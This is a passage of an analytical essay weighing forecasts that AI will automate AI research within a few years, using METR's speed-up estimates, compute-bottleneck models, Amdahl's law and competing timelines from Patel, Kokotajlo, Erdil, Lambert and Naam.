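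People's own estimates show a similar gap. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but said the tools made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

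Its caution is understandable, because people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment in which experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster. Tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is no guide to current models, but the developers' mistake shows why measuring speed is better than polling people about it.

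Such experiments have become difficult to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part in a second experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of all developers and does nothing for the rest. If everyone in the first half stays away, the experiment will find no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

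Even if Anthropic's staff are right that they are 12 times faster, this need not conflict with a doubling of progress. Cotra explains that models improve through more training compute or through better algorithms and data, and that AI labour speeds up only the work on algorithms and data. That work speeds up by less than the increase in labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

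Suppose that 40 per cent of normal progress comes from more training compute and 60 per cent from better algorithms and data, and that compute keeps growing at its usual pace. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, the algorithmic part must be (1.9 − 0.4)/0.6, or 2.5 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments is also unchanged, labour must increase by the square of this, about sixfold. The same calculation for METR's other estimates gives:

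| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.9 | 4.2 | 17 |

Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the staff's estimate of 12. But the table shows that METR's range is compatible with almost anything from slightly more labour to 17 times as much, so the agreement is weak evidence for either number. The calculation also assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

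It does help in interpreting OpenAI's figure. If spending seven times as much on agents gave OpenAI's heaviest users seven times as much useful labour, but they had no extra computing power for experiments, their algorithmic progress would be about 2.6 (√7) times as fast.

### Well-specified tasks and everything else

METR's phrase "well-specified tasks", which is easy to misread in Patel's summary, refers to the tasks in the benchmarks that Anthropic gives its models, not the tasks its researchers do. The index reflects everything that went into the models, including decisions about what to try next. If a shortage of good ideas had made faster coding and testing useless, Anthropic's models would not have improved faster, even if its staff felt they were working faster. The doubling is therefore some evidence that human judgement about which ideas to pursue has not yet held the research back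 much. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

But people still made most of those decisions, so we can't tell from the index how well AI would make them. The researcher who told METR about trying far more ideas was describing how quickly people could implement them. As Brinsa observes, ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping. An AI that replaced the best researchers would also have to choose which experiments to run.

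The index also leaves out abilities that no benchmark measures well. Patel's fifth premise is that gains in AI research produce generally more capable AI, but one would expect a faster rise on coding and mathematics benchmarks whether or not that is true. A company could double its pace on everything in the index without getting any closer to a model that can do his video editor's job. To test the premise, METR would need to track the models' performance on that kind of work over the same period and have people judge the results.

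## Whether years of progress would fit into one

In a comment on Patel's essay, a reader named Jim Farrens asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Farrens wrote that he has such a job and sees nothing there like what Patel describes. Patel replied that he does use AI every day, that whether he has a real job is debatable, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He put IT at 1 per cent of the economy and well-scoped coding at a small fraction of IT. His forecast starts from a few fields with good verifiable proxies, where AI is reaching or passing human level, and he thinks AI research is one of them.

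If Patel is right about that, Jim's experience is weak evidence about when AI will automate AI research. Jim also has weaker tools than the AI companies. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that the companies have stronger unreleased models, and loosely guesses that they run AI with 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders. But Patel's conclusion covers every field, including Jim's. AI has to become good at ordinary jobs at some point between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence.

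### General methods and general abilities

Patel expects this to happen because learning methods generalise, as the transformer and reasoning training did.

However, a general method does not always produce a general model. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) used one training method to produce superhuman players of chess, Go and shogi, but each player was a separate network that could do nothing else. The transformer spread in much the same way. A translation model can't draw, so people trained new transformers to generate images, which they could do because the web has billions of captioned pictures. Finished videos are also easy to find, but few editors keep a record of the cuts they tried and rejected, or of what the client said about them. An automated researcher with a better learning method would still need something for the method to learn from.

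Reasoning training is better evidence for Patel, because the same model that practised on mathematics is often more useful elsewhere. How far this benefit extends is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), draws on Patel's September conversation with Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill. He writes that current techniques solve problems people know how to state, but don't generalise magically to harder, unknown problems in fields where only part of the work can be checked. He considers mathematics an exception. If he is right, AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to most jobs, though it may still be a fair guide to the parts of AI research with a clear score.

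Patel's argument is more convincing if the improvement is in learning itself. He was sceptical in 2025 because models could not learn on the job. If automated researchers found a way for them to do so, a model could learn to edit his videos from his corrections, as a new employee does, without anyone first collecting training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects something like this. He told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that limitations such as the enormous amount of data that models need would disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates.

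AI could speed up existing research without being able to make that kind of discovery. Lambert finds it reasonable to predict that AI will automate research on model designs and data selection within two to three years, but only for the current class of models. He writes that foundational breakthroughs requiring imagination would make him expect a less predictable future. The agents that have done AI research so far mostly tuned or combined known methods, so there isn't yet much evidence that they can make such breakthroughs.

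Even if AI compressed six years of progress into one, that would not guarantee superintelligence in Patel's sense. His unit of progress, the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-6, took models from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem but left them unable to do his editor's job. A second advance of the same size might be just as uneven, with astonishing results in mathematics but mediocre video editing. Or it might be more than enough, since GPT-6 starts from a much higher level than GPT-3 did. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take for AI to do the editor's job.

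### A sixfold speed-up

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and Lambert was using GPT-6 Astra by 19 September 2026. The two models are a little over six years apart, so fitting that progress into one year would take about six times the average pace over that period. If AI progress is already about twice as fast as it used to be, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the current pace would have to triple.

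Software progress would have to speed up by more than six times, because part of the past progress came from larger training runs. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", which are algorithmic improvements that have the same effect as extra compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

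If GPT-6 used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that is about 300 times as many as GPT-3, or growth by a factor of 2.6 a year. If better algorithms and data also contributed a factor of 3 a year, the common estimate for pre-training, they added a factor of about 730 over six years, for a total gain of roughly 220,000 (300 × 730). To achieve that gain in one year, with training compute growing by its usual factor of 2.6, algorithms and data would have to contribute a factor of about 84,000. At 3 a year, that much progress normally takes more than ten years. A sixfold speed-up overall would therefore require work on algorithms and data to go about ten times as fast.

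The required speed-up is smaller if training compute contributed less than this. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. If it accounted for 90 per cent of normal progress, algorithms would have to improve only (6 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 6.6, times as fast. Kaplan's account supports Patel's argument here, because automated researchers can improve algorithms without building data centres.

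### The work that AI does not speed up

Computer designers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It goes back to an argument that Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with several processors. If a share *f* of the original time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a research project lasts 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, those 90 days become nine. The other ten days don't change, so the project takes 19 days. The speed-up is 100/19, or about 5.3, which is slightly less than Patel needs.

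| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 83% (5/6) | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column is the most important. Even if AI does its share instantly, the project still takes as long as the rest of the work. A sixfold speed-up therefore requires AI to speed up work that took at least five-sixths of the original time, and a tenfold speed-up, which algorithms may need, requires at least nine-tenths.

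Lambert thinks AI will soon make the cycle of designing and testing experiments ten times as fast, but not forming hypotheses and building intuition. He adds that people underestimate how much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. If the cycle of experiments takes 70 per cent of a researcher's time and AI doesn't affect the rest, then by the formula research as a whole becomes 2.7 times as fast. That would be a very large change in any field, but it is less than half of what Patel expects.

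The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a more general version of this argument. He expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. The highest level in the chart Anthropic published of its own automation was still at 0 per cent, and he predicts that even complete automation of tasks would not produce a sudden change. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much users have gained.

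Narayanan also worries that researchers who rely on the same few models will end up with the same ideas. Zhou and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since the four copies of Claude in it all chose the same training data within an hour. If copies tend to produce the same ideas, a hundred of them may find little more than ten would.

But even if Narayanan is right about the work between tasks, people could do it much faster than they do now or need to do less of it. That work may take up 30 per cent of a project, but an AI that prepared each decision well might cut it to 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that work happens in sequence, whereas researchers often write code while an experiment runs. And Patel's forecast is about AI that matches the best human researchers, who also do the work between tasks. A company with such an AI wouldn't have to wait for people, though it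 would still have to wait for its experiments.

### Computing power for experiments

OpenAI's 10,000 agents used a lot of computing power on the Navier-Stokes problem, but they could test a step in the argument by reasoning about it. AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, as Brown pointed out to Patel, and thinking harder doesn't make the training finish sooner.

A company with 100,000 GPUs for research can run 100 trials a week if a useful trial occupies 1,000 of them for a week. If it uses half its GPUs to run AI agents, the agents may come up with ten times as many ideas as the staff used to, but the company can run only 50 trials a week. The agents are worth having only if they choose those 50 much better, or find ways to learn the same things from smaller trials.

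How much this matters depends on whether more research labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. Cotra assumes it can, with diminishing returns. In her model, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour if computing power for experiments stays at its usual level, so making progress ten times faster would take 100 times as much labour. Copies of a good enough AI could plausibly supply that much labour.

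Another model assumes that researchers spend a quarter of their time waiting for experiments that cannot be sped up. The two models give similar results for the roughly sixfold increase in labour that METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, but very different results for the increase Patel's argument requires.

| Research labour | Algorithmic progress if it rises with the square root of labour | Algorithmic progress if a quarter of the time is waiting |
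| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3 times | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.9 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 times |

The observed doubling therefore can't show which model is right, as Davidson also concludes. He writes that it is evidence against the most extreme view, on which extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But it doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Such a cap could be above or below the roughly threefold increase on today's pace that Patel's claim requires.

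There are some reasons to think the cap is high. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for training, the same GPUs can run twice as many of many kinds of experiments. Some improvements show up only in large models, where experiments take a lot of compute, but Davidson (2026) judges in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this would slow progress only slightly. METR also saw no clear bottleneck over the coming year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis.

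Kaplan's account supports both sides. His company made some of the most capable models in the world with less training compute than outsiders typically estimated, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because the final training run uses only part of a company's compute. The better algorithms that reduced the compute needed for that run came from a great many experiments, most of which failed or taught the researchers little.

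Even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion very soon treat compute as a limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an illustrative breakdown of one company's computing power, with 64 per cent going to research on making models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. They propose limiting that research to 15 per cent from January 2027, which would cut its computing power by about three-quarters in their example. They roughly estimate that the limit would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A delay of only one year from such a large cut implies that they think compute matters but expect better algorithms to make up for much of the loss. Larsen also helped Patel with his essay.

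Money may limit compute before the supply of chips does. Lambert doubts that the companies can keep giving the same share of their growing compute to internal research, especially when they are planning to go public and face more scrutiny of their finances. A company can't sell the GPU time it uses for experiments. He also warns against mistaking a company's first use of thousands of agents for self-improvement. The sudden gain is real, but it comes from spending more on existing models, and the company can't repeat it without another large increase in spending.

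### How strong the loop is

If compute doesn't limit it, the speed-up could keep growing, with each better model accelerating the work on the next. Cotra estimates a tenfold increase in labour for Anthropic, which she compares to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside. If better models keep increasing this factor, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

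How long several years' worth of progress would take depends heavily on how much the acceleration compounds. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as normal, and the pace doubles again after every two normal years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next two take six, and the two after that take three, so six years of progress takes 21 months. If the pace stayed at twice normal, it would take three years. METR estimates that the current pace is only 1.4 times normal when it includes models from all developers. If progress started at that pace and sped up by 40 per cent each time instead of doubling, six years of progress would take 38 months.

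Cotra's extrapolation depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that METR's estimate of a doubling is accurate and that most of the doubling is due to AI. It also assumes that labour can substitute for experiments, as in the square-root model, and that models will keep multiplying what researchers can do, even though she expects each new improvement to be harder to find than the last.

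The futurist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is much too weak. On the best current data, he writes, it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He argues that AI research in practice is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the same pace takes ever more resources, and that ideas get harder to find. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing down. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology.

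Naam's estimate can be put on a scale where a strength of 1 means that each improvement leads to another of equal size, so the loop just sustains itself. At a strength of 0.2, an improvement leads to a second one a fifth as large, which leads to a third one a twenty-fifth the size of the first. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25, so AI would add a quarter to whatever progress came from people and new hardware. At 0.1, it would add about a ninth.

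In his September essay, Naam argued, among other points, that there were no signs of acceleration. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic and a graph from OpenAI made that harder to maintain. The graph showed the log-perplexity (held-out loss) of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

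Seven is more than the sixfold speed-up Patel needs, but it measures how quickly the loss fell rather than general progress. A company can lower its loss by training a larger model, finding a better algorithm or adding more code to the training data, and only some of this involves automated research. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, and much of the recent progress came from it. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among, went from falling about 2 per cent a year to falling about 14 per cent a year. Nobody has a reliable way to convert that change into years of general progress.

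Years of progress could fit into one, as Patel suggests, even if Naam is right about the loop. Progress needs a self-sustaining loop to keep accelerating, but a sixfold speed-up could come from a single large increase in research labour. If a company went from a few thousand human researchers to the equivalent of hundreds of thousands, its research would speed up once and could then stay at the new pace for a while. Davidson similarly thinks full automation would make progress much faster even if it never accelerated again. He considers the recent evidence a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but says one may or may not happen.

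The time each round of the loop takes also limits how fast progress can go. *AI 2027* and similar forecasts sometimes give the impression that progress could become almost instantaneous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a fixed date. In the example above, the rounds last 12 months, six months, three months and so on. They cannot keep getting shorter if a company needs at least three months to train and test a new model.

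That floor would matter less to Patel than to someone who predicts an infinite explosion. If each round took three months and produced two normal years of progress, a company would make eight years of progress in a year, more than the six Patel needs. But it is unclear whether three months' worth of experiments would be enough for that much progress in each round.

### Rival forecasts

Two weeks after publishing his essay, Patel had Kokotajlo debate Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel summarises their main disagreement as how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20, though Erdil himself says 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

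Erdil attributes the difference to how strongly each of them believes in a feedback loop with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data. In that scenario, AI would use the same resources so much more efficiently that the field might make ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. His median date for full automation is 2040, consistent with his 10 to 20 per cent. He thinks a rapid explosion might happen soon, but that AI will probably have to improve in slower ways. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

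Kokotajlo also co-wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published three days before Patel's essay. It separates two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. The later one is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Patel's superintelligence. All the group's forecasters now consider the first milestone likely in 2027 unless the companies deliberately slow down, and give the second a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028.

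Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the first milestone. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extending the company's automation figures gives late 2027. The group's full model, which includes the effect of automation on the pace of progress, gives February 2027 if AI already makes that pace 1.7 times as fast. It gives a later date if the forecasters also assume the figure was 1.2 in May.

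These methods agree more closely than one would expect from independent evidence, but they aren't independent. They rely heavily on data from one company, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given under a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. If that speed-up is real, the model was probably wrong about something important, and feeding the figure back into it may not correct the mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but came to no strong conclusions.

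The forecasts below all date from September to November 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
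| Schulman, in Lambert | AI surpasses top experts at all work on a computer | In 3–4 years |
| O'Neill, in Lambert | AI surpasses top experts at all work on a computer | In 5–10 years |
| Richard Ngo, in Lambert | Superintelligence | Not within 8 years |

Schulman also expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. In Lambert's account, O'Neill expects this to take five to ten years, because researchers still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. According to 张's summary of the same conversation, however, all three researchers found two years credible, so O'Neill's view is less certain than it appears in the table. Mowshowitz's view is between those of the AI Futures Project and the sceptics. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far under 50 per cent, and thinks some people are treating a real possibility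 as the expected outcome.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, named after his own scenario, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and that rapid progress will continue, but not that this leads to a fast takeoff. His first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow to produce a massive acceleration while the costs of scaling rise exponentially. He also thinks that adding parallel agents brings diminishing returns, and that limited resources and company politics, which AI can do little about, make it harder to build a strong model. Lambert gives no date of his own, but he agrees closely with Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks people with short timelines will turn out to be right about the direction but wrong about the facts.

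The sceptics have a poor record of predicting what AI would be able to do. Williams, who is sympathetic to them, recalls a 2022 forecasting tournament in which forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. A scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. This record is a good reason to take short timelines seriously. But it concerns abilities that people were building with rapidly growing computing power, so it is weaker evidence about how much faster research would go if AI did the work and computing power grew no faster than before.
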